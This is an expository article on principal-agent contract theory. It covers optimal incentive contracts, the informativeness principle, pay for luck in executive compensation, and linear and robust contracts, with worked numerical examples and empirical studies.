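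The method also yields few general results about how pay varies with the outcome. With two efforts, the likelihood ratio property guarantees that pay rises with the outcome. With three or more, it guarantees this if a version of the convexity condition also holds. Without that condition, Grossman and Hart could show only that pay does not fall everywhere, because pay at each outcome depends on how well that outcome separates the planned effort from several tempting alternatives at once.

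Grossman and Hart assume a finite number of outcomes. For continuous outcomes, Mirrlees kept the equation and added constraints to rule out particular rival efforts, which Ke and Ryan call no-jump constraints. The difficulty is knowing which rival efforts to include. Ke and Ryan's method needs only the likelihood ratio property and adds a single constraint, for the rival effort that is hardest to deter. Azevedo and Wolff solve the problem with the equation alone, look for an effort the agent would prefer, add a constraint against it, and repeat until they find none. This takes 93 to 356 milliseconds. In 2004, Edward Simpson Prescott needed 51 minutes to solve a similar problem on a grid of 100 efforts and 50 outcomes, though some of the gain since then comes from faster computers.

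### A contract that can always be improved

All these methods are meant to find the best contract, but Mirrlees showed that one may not exist. Suppose again that the outcome is effort plus normally distributed luck, now with standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio is (x − a)/σ², which has no lower limit, so the right side of the optimality condition, λ + μ(x − a)/σ², is negative at very low outcomes. The left side, 1/U′(s), is always positive, so no payment satisfies the condition there.

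To see what goes wrong, suppose σ is 1, the agent's utility from pay s is log s, his disutility of effort a is a²/4 and his reservation utility is −1. If the principal could see his effort, she would pay him 1 for an effort of 2, and her average profit would be 1.

When the principal cannot see the agent's effort, she can pay a flat wage unless the outcome falls below some very low cutoff, and almost nothing if it does. Let D be the utility the agent loses when that happens, and let the cutoff be z standard deviations below the planned effort of 2. At that effort, a little more effort lowers the chance of the penalty by φ(z) per unit, where φ is the standard normal density, and costs him 1 per unit. He therefore chooses an effort of 2 if D = 1/φ(z). In all the cases below, the cutoff is at or below zero and his expected utility has a single peak, so no other effort is better for him.

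The penalty lowers his average utility by D times the chance that it applies. To keep him, she has to raise his utility by the same amount at every outcome. With logarithmic utility, this means raising every payment by the same percentage.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below planned effort | Chance of penalty | Penalty, in utility | Average utility lost | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
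| 2 | 1 in 44 | 18.5 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 226 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 7,470 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 165 million | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 10²² | 0.10 | 0.90 |

As the cutoff falls, the penalty has to grow, but the chance of incurring it shrinks faster, and the average utility lost is always less than 1/z. Stole explains that very low outcomes under a normal distribution are so informative about effort that the gain outweighs the harm from the risk.

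The principal's profit can come as close to 1 as she likes but can never equal 1, because that would require a constant wage, and the agent would then do nothing. For any contract she chooses, another with a lower cutoff and a harsher penalty is better, so no best contract exists.

Such contracts would be absurd in practice. Getting from 0.82 to 0.90 requires a penalty that would apply about once in 10²³ tasks, and the agent would have to believe that luck follows the normal distribution even that far out. The result also requires a likelihood ratio with no lower limit. The repairman's ratio never goes below −1/a, its value when the machine breaks down at once, so even the worst outcome is only moderate evidence against him. Holmström calls his example exceptional because it needs no limits on pay. Grossman and Hart assume a finite number of outcomes, each possible at every effort level,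 so their ratio has a lower limit too, and they prove that a best contract exists.

### Limits on pay

To address cases where no best contract exists, Holmström requires pay to stay between a fixed minimum and x plus a fixed amount. He also requires the total movement in s(x), up and down, to stay below some bound, which can be large enough to allow every contract of practical interest.

Suppose that the agent in the last example must always get at least a hundredth of his normal wage. The penalty can then lower his utility by at most log 100, or about 4.6. To keep his effort at 2, the principal can set the cutoff at most 1.1 standard deviations below that level. With the cutoff there, he will miss it about 13 per cent of the time even at an effort of 2, and her profit is about 0.39. She could do somewhat better with pay that varies more gradually, but she can no longer avoid the trade-off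 between risk and incentives.

Penalties work differently when the range of possible outcomes moves with effort, as in Holmström's case of effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the same agent receives a wage of 1 for any outcome of at least 2 and 0.37 for anything lower, the lower wage is a penalty of 1 in utility. If his effort falls 0.1 short of 2, he has a 10 per cent chance of the penalty, an average loss of 0.1, while he gains slightly less than 0.1 from the lower effort. He therefore works as planned and never incurs the penalty. A best contract exists, and it needs only a moderate penalty. The optimality condition cannot be used to find it because f drops suddenly to zero at the edges of the range, so f_a does not exist there.

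### The first-order approach when pay has a minimum

A minimum on pay ensures that a best contract exists, but it undermines Jewitt's argument. Pay stays at the minimum and then starts to rise, and because of this kink the agent's utility is no longer a concave function of the outcome. With normal luck and logarithmic utility, Jewitt's requirements on the shape of utility and luck hold if there is no minimum, but then no best contract exists. His theorem does not cover the best contract under a minimum.

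Azevedo and Wolff, in a September 2026 version of their paper, show that the shortcut is still valid in many such cases if the agent's reservation utility is high enough. In one of their examples, the agent has 50,000 dollars of wealth and logarithmic utility, his effort is worth around 100,000 dollars to the principal, and luck has a standard deviation of 50,000 dollars. If he would accept the job even on terms as bad for him as losing 1,000 dollars, the best contract pays him nothing unless output is fairly high. He is then tempted to give up, and the shortcut fails because its equation checks only nearby efforts. The shortcut gives the right contract for all the positive reservation wages they plot, because the principal then has to pay him something at lower outcomes too, which makes working more attractive compared with giving up.

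Their theorem requires the agent to be at least moderately risk-averse. It also requires a region of low outcomes whose probability falls at a diminishing rate as effort rises. The normal, exponential and Poisson distributions all have such a region. A "high enough" reservation wage could be implausibly high, so they also solved 25 numerical cases. In every case except those with Student's t distribution, which they included as a hard test, the shortcut worked at all reservation wages above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly above what the agent would get if the principal could ignore the participation constraint.

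The theorem takes the planned effort as given and finds the cheapest contract for it. Azevedo and Wolff leave the case where the principal also chooses the effort for later work, although the shortcut did well in their numerical examples of it. They also discuss two recent working papers. Marcus Opp (2025) proves that the shortcut is valid for some cases with exponential luck, the repairman's distribution. Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels (2026) give conditions under which it holds at high reservation utility when the agent can also choose an action that isn't simply more or less effort.

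## Which signals are worth putting in the contract

The contracts so far have based pay on the outcome alone. A principal usually sees other things too, such as a supervisor's report, a time sheet, competitors' results or the reason a machine stopped. Holmström's 1979 article gives a test for which of them she should use. Call the extra signal y and suppose that both parties see it. She can then write a rule s(x,y), and the optimality condition becomes

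1/U′(s(x,y)) = λ + μ f_a(x,y,a)/f(x,y,a),

where f is now the joint density of x and y. At a given outcome, pay should differ between two values of y only if the likelihood ratio differs. This leads to the informativeness principle: a contract that uses y can make both parties strictly better off if and only if x is not a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y) with respect to a.

### What a sufficient statistic is

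Someone can estimate how often a bent coin lands heads by tossing it a hundred times and writing down every result in order. He can learn as much about the coin from the number of heads as from the whole list, because every order with the same number of heads is equally likely, however bent the coin is. Statisticians call the number of heads a sufficient statistic for the list.

In the same way, the outcome is sufficient if effort has no influence on the odds of y once x is fixed. The joint density then splits into two factors,

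f(x,y,a) = h(x,a) g(x,y),

and only h contains effort. When we divide f_a by f, g cancels and y disappears from the likelihood ratio.

In the project worth 100, success has a probability of 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he slacks. Suppose the customer writes a letter of praise after half of all successes and never after a failure. Letters arrive with probability 0.4 under hard work and 0.2 under slacking, so a letter by itself is good evidence of effort. But the principal already knows that the project succeeded, so the letter adds no information about his effort. She should ignore it, as the insurer in the earlier example ignores the size of the damage when care affects only the chance of an accident.

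Now suppose that she can look up in the building's entry log whether the agent was at his desk on one random afternoon. Whatever the outcome, the probability is 0.6 if he works hard and 0.5 if he slacks. This is much weaker evidence than a letter, but the outcome does not already contain it, so the best contract uses it:

| | Pay if at his desk | Pay if away | Pay without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
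| Success | 50.1 | 44.8 | 49 |
| Failure | 10.4 | 0.9 | 4 |

Average pay falls from 40 to about 39.7, and the agent's utility stays at 4.

### Why the principle holds

The proof has to show that an uninformative signal is worthless and that an informative one never is.

Suppose a contract uses the customer's letters, and pays 64 after a success with a letter and 36 after a success without one. The agent's utility from pay is then 8 or 6, with equal chances. A fixed payment of 49 after every success gives him the same average utility of 7, and costs the principal 49 instead of an average of 50. The change does not affect his effort, because half of all successes bring a letter however hard he works. The principal can do the same with any uninformative signal by paying, at each outcome, the fixed amount that gives the agent the same average utility.

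If the log is informative, the principal can improve on the contract that pays 49 or 4 and ignores it. After a success, she adds 0.1 to the agent's utility if he was at his desk and subtracts 0.15 if he was not. These changes average to zero if he works hard. If he slacks, they lower his utility by an average of 0.025 after a success, or 0.01 overall. Slacking is now slightly less attractive, so she can move the payments for success and failure closer together. Incentives cost her 4 per unit of utility in this example, so she saves about 0.04, while compensating him for the new risk costs her 0.012.

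If the principal makes the adjustment half as large, the saving halves to 0.02 but the cost of the risk falls by three quarters, to 0.003. However weak the signal, a small enough adjustment saves more than the risk costs because, as Holmström points out, both parties are practically risk-neutral towards a tiny gamble on y. The principal can then pass part of her gain to the agent, making both better off.

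According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for Holmström's Nobel prize, Steven Shavell also proved in 1979 that informative signals have value, but did not prove that only informative signals do.

### A component the repairman cannot control

Holmström applies the result to the machine repairman, whose effort a is the average life of the component he looks after. The machine now has a second component, with an average life of k, that he cannot influence. The machine stops when either component fails, and x is the time it has run.

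If the principal can tell that the agent's component failed, the likelihood ratio is (x − a)/a², as before. If she can tell that the other component failed, the ratio is x/a², which is never evidence against the agent because his component was still working at time x. If she cannot tell which one failed, the ratio is the average of these two, weighted by the probability of each cause. This average is (x − m)/a², where m = ak/(a + k) is the average running time.

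In each case √s equals λ plus μ times the ratio. The incentive constraint makes μ equal to a³(1 + a/k) if she can identify the cause and a³(1 + a/k)² if she cannot. Suppose that a and k are both 1/2 and that the repairman must get a utility of 3/4, as in the original example, so λ is 1/2. If she doesn't know the cause, she pays him 4x². If she knows it, she pays x² when his component failed and (x + 1/2)² when the other one did.

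| Running time | Pay if cause unknown | Pay if his component failed | Pay if the other failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |

If the other component fails at once, the principal learns nothing about the repairman and pays him the benchmark wage of 0.25. In Holmström's similar example from farming, if a natural disaster destroys the crop, the workers' pay should fall no more than ordinary risk-sharing requires.

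When the principal cannot tell which component failed, she has to treat every early breakdown as partly the repairman's fault and every late one as partly to his credit. The running time is then less informative about his effort, so his pay has to vary more with it to give him the same incentive. With these numbers, μ is 1/2 instead of 1/4.

| Cheapest way to get an effort of 1/2 | Average pay | Part that compensates for risk |
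|---|---|---|
| Effort visible | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only his component can fail | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| Either can fail, cause known | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Either can fail, cause unknown | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Knowing the cause of failure halves the compensation for risk, but the cost is still higher than with the one-component machine, because the other component often fails first and hides how long the agent's would have lasted. The table holds effort fixed. If running time were worth only 1 per unit, as in the original example, an effort of 1/2 would no longer be profitable with the second component, and the principal would ask for less.

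### Cost, value and simple contracts

The principle assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect or write into the contract. If looking up the entry log cost 0.5, the principal would lose money by doing it every time, because it saves her only 0.31. Holmström suggests investigating only when the outcome is bad. If she consults the log only after failures, she still saves 0.28 and pays an average of 0.1 for lookups, because one project in five fails. She could also check at random, and very rare checks would be enough if they revealed effort exactly and she could impose severe penalties.

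The informativeness principle also does not measure how much a signal is worth. If the log found a hard-working agent at his desk 51 per cent of the time and a slacker 50 per cent of the time, it would still be informative, but it would save the principal only about 0.003. No signal can be worth more than what the principal would gain from observing effort directly. In Mirrlees's example, where luck is normally distributed and penalties are unlimited, that gain is practically zero.

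Holmström also warns that an informative signal may have no value if the parties use only a limited class of contracts, such as linear rules. For example, suppose y shows whether markets were calm or turbulent, and turbulence makes the outcome x noisier without changing its average. The best contract would make pay depend more on the outcome in calm markets. But a linear rule, which adds a fixed share of x to a fixed multiple of y, can only use y to pay a different lump sum in each kind of market. If the agent cares only about the average and variance of his pay, these lump sums add risk without any incentive.

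Even a simple contract can use some of the information in a signal. Holmström shows that, under mild conditions, if a signal is valuable, then some yes-or-no version of it is valuable too. He suggests this as a reason why contracts based on yes-or-no signals are common. The informativeness principle applies only to signals for judging the agent, not to information that helps the parties decide what to do.

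### Comparing one signal with another

The principal can use the informativeness principle to decide whether to add a signal to those she already has, but she may also have to choose between two signals. Holmström thought that, roughly, a signal is more valuable the more it makes the likelihood ratio vary, but he found this hard to formalise. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, turned the idea into a criterion by which one set of signals is better than another if its likelihood ratio is a mean-preserving spread of the other's, meaning that it has the same average but is more spread out.

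The repairman's two contracts illustrate this. If the principal doesn't know the cause of the failure, the ratio for each running time is the average of a higher and a lower ratio that she would use if she did, so knowing the cause spreads the ratios out. With the repairman's square-root utility, the compensation for risk is a² divided by the variance of the ratio. That variance is 4 when only his component can fail, 2 when either component can fail and the principal knows which did, and 1 when she doesn't know.

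Kim's criterion can rank more sets of signals than either Holmström's condition or the older ordering by the statistician David Blackwell, which requires one signal to be a garbled version of the other. It still leaves some pairs unranked. *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* finds that Kim's criterion can seldom compare two policies for when to audit the agent, and offers another criterion that often can.

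### More than one way to shirk

Holmström's proof relies on the first-order approach, so it considers only small changes in effort. In the project example, when the agent could also choose a middle effort, a contract that deterred the middle effort also deterred slacking. A signal that distinguishes hard work from slacking but not from the middle effort would then be worthless to a principal who wants hard work.

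Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, therefore ask whether a signal is globally informative, meaning that it helps distinguish the planned effort from every alternative. They found that even a globally informative signal may have no value in the contract. In their example, the agent has two equally easy ways to avoid the planned effort. Both make success less likely, but one mostly removes successes that come with a signal of 1, and the other mostly removes those that come with a signal of 0. Paying more when the signal is 1 deters the first way of shirking but encourages the second by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal.

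This depends on an exact tie. If the costs or probabilities change slightly, one of the two ways becomes harder to deter and the signal becomes valuable. Chaigneau and his co-authors prove that such ties are so rare that a globally informative signal is almost always valuable, unless the first-best is already possible.

### When pay cannot respond

A limit on pay is a more common reason for a signal to be worthless. The risk-neutral agent without savings, for example, gets 50 after success and nothing after failure. The principal cannot pay him less than nothing, so checking the entry log after a failure does not help her, although that is when it helped most with the risk-averse agent. After a success, however, she can pay the risk-neutral agent 71.4 if the log shows him at his desk and nothing if it does not, which lowers average pay from 40 to 34.3.

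*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) studies this problem when pay also has an upper limit. A risk-neutral manager then gets the minimum pay below some threshold and the maximum above it, and a signal matters only if it is informative at the threshold. For example, most firms do not tie pay to how much creditors recover in a bankruptcy, because the manager will normally lose his job anyway.

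A signal can also change how strongly the outcome indicates effort. In Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, a low number of competitors is favourable evidence about an established firm's manager, who may have driven rivals away with better products. But it also makes any given profit easier to earn. If this second effect is stronger, the manager should have to reach a higher profit threshold before he is paid, even though the signal alone is evidence in his favour.

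### Do firms pay executives for luck?

A signal can be informative because it helps measure luck, even if it doesn't directly measure effort. If a company's performance is the chief executive's effort plus the effect of the oil price plus other luck, the shareholders can subtract the effect of the oil price and base pay on the rest. The executive then bears less risk and has the same incentive to work. Comparing the executive with competitors who face the same conditions, which economists call relative performance evaluation, works the same way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that economists can test this prediction without knowing how risk-averse executives are.

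Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether companies filter luck out of CEO pay, using data on large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They used the oil price to predict each company's performance and measured how pay responded to the predicted part. If companies filtered out luck, pay would not respond to that part. A 1 per cent rise in shareholder wealth went with a 0.38 per cent rise in pay in general, and a 0.35 per cent rise when the oil price was the cause. With accounting returns, pay responded more to luck than to performance in general, but the estimate was imprecise.

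They found the same pattern in 792 large companies in various industries, using exchange rates and average industry performance as measures of luck. Options are rarely indexed to the market. A board could in principle offset this by adjusting the salary and bonus, but in these companies salary and bonus responded to luck too.

Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that some chief executives in effect set their own pay, and that shareholders are less likely to notice a large pay package in a good year. One more large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent. They also considered whether pay follows luck because an executive's value to other employers rises with the fortunes of the industry, or because the board wants him to forecast and respond to changes in luck. Both reasons would apply just as much in companies with a large shareholder on the board, so neither explains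 the reduction. The evidence supports their view that some pay for luck is a failure of governance, though most of it remained when a large shareholder joined the board.

In his prize lecture, Holmström agrees that filtering out luck is often right but doubts that companies should fully remove the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. These executives also decide how much to invest, and that decision should depend on the oil price. The 1979 model leaves out the investment decision because its agent chooses only how hard to work.

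The pattern has lasted. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, found that a 10 per cent rise in the oil price was associated with a 2 per cent rise in executive pay at 78 American oil and gas companies over 24 years. The effect was larger at companies with more insiders on the board, and pay rose more when the oil price went up than it fell when the price went down.

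Economists often took this kind of asymmetry as a sign that executives exploit shareholders. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested for the asymmetry across industries with data from 1992 to 2014 and found none in over 200 specifications. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Asymmetry may still exist in oil and gas, but it is not a general feature of executive pay. Their result does not explain why pay responds to luck at all.

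The evidence on relative performance evaluation also conflicts with the simple theory. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, note that companies often say they use it, yet managers' pay has little correlation with competitors' performance. They also describe a possible drawback for shareholders, since a manager judged against rivals gains from hurting them, for example by cutting prices. Holmström points out that comparing people who work together discourages them from cooperating.

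Annual pay may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Long-Term Pay for Performance*, a study of chief executives' whole time in office, found that pay rewarded those who did better than their peers but hardly penalised those who did worse, because boards gave the underperformers extra shares and options. However, boards were significantly more likely to dismiss underperformers.

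## Paying a fixed share of the outcome

Holmström's condition can produce contracts of almost any shape, but many real contracts are simple. Salespeople earn a commission, pieceworkers earn a rate per item, and sharecroppers keep a fraction of the harvest. These are linear contracts, in which pay is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the outcome. In his prize lecture, Holmström concedes that his condition cannot explain the universal use of piece rates, because the likelihood ratios in so many kinds of work cannot all have the same shape.

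Linear contracts are also easy to analyse, because the principal has to choose only two numbers. But an economist who assumes a linear contract cannot explain why people use one, and may miss trade-offs that a different contract would reveal. Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom therefore looked for conditions under which a linear contract is best.

### The formula for the share

The agent's pay is α + βx, where α is the fixed part and β is his share of the outcome. The outcome is x = a + θ, where a is his effort and θ is normally distributed luck with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs him ca²/2 in money, where c is a constant, so he ends up with α + βx − ca²/2. His utility from a net amount w is −e^(−rw), where the constant r measures his risk aversion, which with this function does not depend on his wealth. Holmström's 1979 model instead subtracts the disutility of effort from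 the utility of pay.

The certainty equivalent of a risky payment is the sure sum that the agent would like just as much. With this utility function and normal luck, it is the average payment minus r/2 times the variance. The variance of the agent's pay is β²σ², so his certainty equivalent is

α + βa − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2.

A little more effort brings him β per unit and costs him ca per unit, so he chooses

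a = β/c.

If the principal could see his effort, she would ask for 1/c, because each unit of effort adds a full unit to the outcome.

Her own average profit is a − βa − α. Adding the agent's certainty equivalent gives the total that the two of them share:

a − ca²/2 − rβ²σ²/2.

The fixed part α has dropped out, because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal sets α so that the agent gets exactly what he could earn elsewhere, and keeps the rest. She therefore wants the β that makes the total as large as possible. With a = β/c, a slightly higher share adds (1 − β)/c per unit through extra effort and costs rβσ² per unit in extra risk. These are equal when

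β = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

The share falls when the agent is more risk-averse or luck matters more. It also falls when c is larger, because the agent's effort then responds less to a higher share. The table uses r = 2 and c = 1 and assumes the agent could earn nothing elsewhere.

| Variance of luck | Share β | Effort | Compensation for risk | Fixed part α | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no luck) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
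| 0.125 (calm) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 (noisy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

In the noisy setting, the principal cuts the agent's share so much that she pays him no more for bearing risk than in the calm one. Most of her loss in the noisy setting comes from his lower effort.

A negative α means that the agent pays for the job. If he could earn 0.3 elsewhere, α would be 0.3 higher in every row and β would stay the same. Without a fixed part, the share would have to attract the agent as well as motivate him. In this example, once the variance is above 0.5, he would turn down any contract that paid only a share, however large, because the risk would outweigh his gain. The simulations by Leitner, Wall and Reinwald use a rule without a fixed part.

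The formula gives the best linear contract, but if the agent chooses his effort only once, a nonlinear contract can do better here. Because luck is normally distributed and the agent's utility has no lower limit, the principal could use Mirrlees's rare, enormous penalties. In the row with a variance of 0.5, they would raise her profit from 0.25 to nearly 0.5.

### An agent who can see how he is doing

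In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmström and Milgrom (1987) dropped the assumption that the agent chooses his effort only once. Consider a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short of it near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may delay sales so that they count toward the next month's target. A commission pays her the same share of each sale, however much she has already sold.

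A penalty below a very low cutoff has a similar weakness. It works in Mirrlees's example because the agent has to choose his effort before he knows anything about his luck. An agent who can watch the running total can ease off whenever it is well above the cutoff and work hard only when it comes close.

In their simplest model, the agent sells one unit or nothing each day and chooses each day's effort knowing everything that has happened before. The principal pays him at the end and can base the payment on the whole record. The agent's risk aversion doesn't depend on his wealth, so his past earnings don't affect his attitude to later risks. A given level of effort also costs him the same every day. The best contract for the remaining days is therefore the same after a good start as after a bad one, and each day has the same terms, a base payment plus a bonus for a sale. Over the month this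 adds up to a fixed sum plus a fixed amount per sale.

They also have a version in continuous time. The outcome follows a Brownian motion, a path of countless tiny random movements, and the agent's effort sets its average rate of change. The best contract is linear in the final outcome, and the agent works at a constant rate. The final outcome is then his effort plus normally distributed luck, so the solution is the one derived above. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) point out that the simple model's two questionable assumptions, a linear contract and a single choice of effort, exactly offset each other.

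### Objections to the 1987 argument

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, object that manipulation by the agent plays no part in much of the 1987 proof. They also note that most of its results concern pay that is linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, and such pay need not be linear in profit. For example, the best contract for one day might pay 0, 1 or 3 for a profit of 0, 1 or 2. The agent would then earn 2 for two days with a profit of 1 each, but 3 for one day with 0 and one with 2, although the total profit is the same.

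Hellwig and Schmidt get closer to the intuition about manipulation by assuming that the principal sees only the total profit at the end and that the agent can secretly destroy some of it. Under the contract in the example, five days with a profit of 1 make a total of 5 and earn the agent 5, while two days with a profit of 2 make a total of 4 and earn him 6. An agent with a total of 5 would therefore gain by destroying one unit and pretending to have had two days with a profit of 2. To prevent this, pay must never fall as the total rises. They prove that, with many short periods, this restriction makes a linear contract approximately the best.

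The result also depends on how chance affects the outcome. Hellwig and Schmidt report that if chance causes occasional large jumps instead of many small movements, the best contract can remain far from linear however often the agent adjusts his effort. The argument for a fixed share fits a salesperson with many small customers better than one who lands a huge order every few years.

Müller (2000), in *Asymptotic efficiency in dynamic principal-agent problems*, raises a more serious problem. If the agent can change his effort only at fixed moments, however close together, the principal can again come as close as she likes to the first-best by using a random spot check and payments that jump at a cutoff. The agent does not know when the check will come, so he cannot wait to see how he is doing. The 1987 model with separate periods avoids this only because it has a finite number of possible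 outcomes, as in Grossman and Hart's model. Observing progress is therefore not enough to rule out penalty contracts. The agent must be able to react without delay, or the possible outcomes or penalties must have limits.

Even with continuous adjustment, the linear result requires that the agent's risk aversion is constant and that conditions stay the same. In Sannikov's (2008) continuous-time model, the best contract is approximately linear over short periods but complicated in the long run, and the agent eventually retires on a constant income. Holmström and Milgrom said in 1991 that their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

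### A principal who does not know what the agent can do

At the end of their 1987 paper, Holmström and Milgrom suggested that linear contracts are probably popular because they are robust, and doubted that a traditional model could show this well. Carroll took up the suggestion in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), where the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent, but the agent may have others that she has never thought of. She doesn't put probabilities on these, and judges each contract by the least it could earn her.

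Suppose that a contract pays the agent a third of the outcome, and that the principal knows of an action that would leave the agent with 400 on average after his costs. He will choose another action only if it leaves him with at least 400. His share of the outcome must then average at least 400, so the principal's two-thirds must average at least 800, even if she doesn't know what the other action is.

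Other contracts protect her less well. Say she knows only that the agent can work hard, at a cost to him of 20, and produce 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Both parties are risk-neutral, and she can never take money from him. She compares a half share of the outcome with a bonus of 50 for any outcome of 60 or more. If the agent works hard, both contracts pay him 40 on average and leave her 40. But he may have another action, unknown to her, that costs him nothing and produces 60 with probability slightly above 0.4, and nothing otherwise. Under the bonus contract, this action earns him slightly more than the 20 he nets from hard work, so he chooses it and she gets about 4 on average. With the half share, it would earn him only about 12, so he works hard. Under the half share, no unknown action can leave her with less than 20 on average.

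Carroll proves that some linear contract always gives the principal the best guarantee. Under any other contract, some mixture of outcomes is worst for her among those that pay the agent at least as much as he could get from the known actions. Some straight line touches the contract at this worst case and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the principal uses this line as the contract instead, the agent gets at least as much from the known actions as before, and her guarantee is at least as good. She can then drop any fixed payment, since it costs her money and does not affect his choice.

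For a known action with cost k and average outcome y, the best share is √(k/y), and the guarantee is (√y − √k)². With a cost of 20 and an average outcome of 80, the share is one half and the guarantee is 20. The share depends on the ratio of the cost to the average outcome, and the amount of luck does not affect it, whereas in the earlier formula luck and risk aversion keep the share below one.

The proof assumes, among other things, that pay has a lower limit, since otherwise the principal would sell the project to the risk-neutral agent for a fixed price. It also assumes that the unknown actions are varied enough to include the worst case. Carroll says the model does not suit situations where the agent might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing the whole output. He also warns economists against citing the result to justify a linear contract in a model where the principal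 knows everything, because the best share there is generally different.

### Recent work on robust contracts

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) assumes that the principal knows all the agent's possible efforts and the average outcome of each, but not how outcomes vary around that average. Suppose there is a single task and outcomes lie between 0 and 100. For all she knows, the outcome is always either 0 or 100. In that case, only the payments at those two points matter, and a contract that follows a straight line between them costs the same and gives the same incentives as the original. The expected cost of the straight-line contract depends only on the average outcome, so it performs equally well under every other distribution with the same averages, while the original contract may do worse.

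Paul Dütting and others proved the single-task result in 2019, and Zuo extends it to several tasks. Zuo also finds a stronger result for a team whose members do not know the distribution either. If any member's pay is not a straight-line function of the outcome, the only equilibrium that holds for every possible distribution has nobody working.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents Carroll's result together with the single-task version of Zuo's. In both, the principal guards against the worst case, so she can earn less than she could have if she knows more than the model assumes. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the largest possible shortfall of a linear contract relative to the best contract grows in proportion to the number of actions the agent can take.

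Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that in Carroll's setting the principal can do better by drawing the agent's share at random. The unknown action that is worst for her under one share is not the worst under another. Her gain can be arbitrarily large. The agent still receives an ordinary linear contract and does not need to know that she drew the share at random. Randomizing helps only if the set of actions is settled before she draws the share. If the set could depend on the draw, Carroll's single contract would again be the best.

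Kambhampati and co-authors also cite related models in which a nonlinear contract gives the best guarantee. The case for linear contracts is therefore strong when the principal knows very little about the agent's options, but it depends on exactly what she does not know.

### Jobs with more than one task

These arguments concern the shape of the contract. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom studied how large the share should be when the job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. Their example is paying teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write well. A bonus for test scores may lead teachers to work harder, but also gives them a reason to neglect what the tests miss.

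The linear model shows how much this matters. Let a₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which the school can measure with some noise, and a₂ the effort on other skills, which it cannot measure at all. A unit of a₁ is worth 1 to the school and a unit of a₂ is worth b. The teacher's cost is a₁²/2 + a₂²/2 + ka₁a₂, less an amount for the pleasure of teaching, so the teacher does some of both without a bonus. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy. When the bonus raises a₁ by one unit, a₂ falls by k units, which costs the school kb. The best share is

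β = (1 − kb)/(1 + rσ²(1 − k²)).

If the tasks do not compete, k is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one with c = 1. With r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best share is 0.5. If k is 0.5 and the two kinds of effort are equally valuable, the share falls to 0.29. If k is still 0.5 but the unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as the measured effort, the best share is zero, even if test scores measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and the teacher does not mind risk. The school can encourage the unmeasured work only by reducing the reward for the measured work.

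Holmström and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a contractor who renovates a house. He can spend his time on finishing quickly, which the owner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which she cannot. Both are equally tiring, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his time into speed, so the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if he is risk-neutral. The result assumes that he enjoys working up to a point, so that he will do some work for a fixed wage and divide his time as the owner asks. Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, while commercial building contracts, whose quality standards are easier to specify and check, often do. They acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel any agreed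 deadline.

The agent may also be able to raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose the measure is a₁ + a₂, but only a₁ has any value, and each costs the agent half its square. With a share β he does β of each, so the total gain is β − β². The best share is therefore one half, even though there is no luck in the measure.

Holmström's lecture gives two examples of such manipulation. Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day and rewarded them for selling more products to each customer. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about 2.6 million dollars, and it paid 185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation of the 2009 school tests found cheating in 44 of 56 schools and found that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. People in both cases said they had felt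 extreme pressure to perform. The model predicts this kind of distortion, but not how far people will go in breaking the law.

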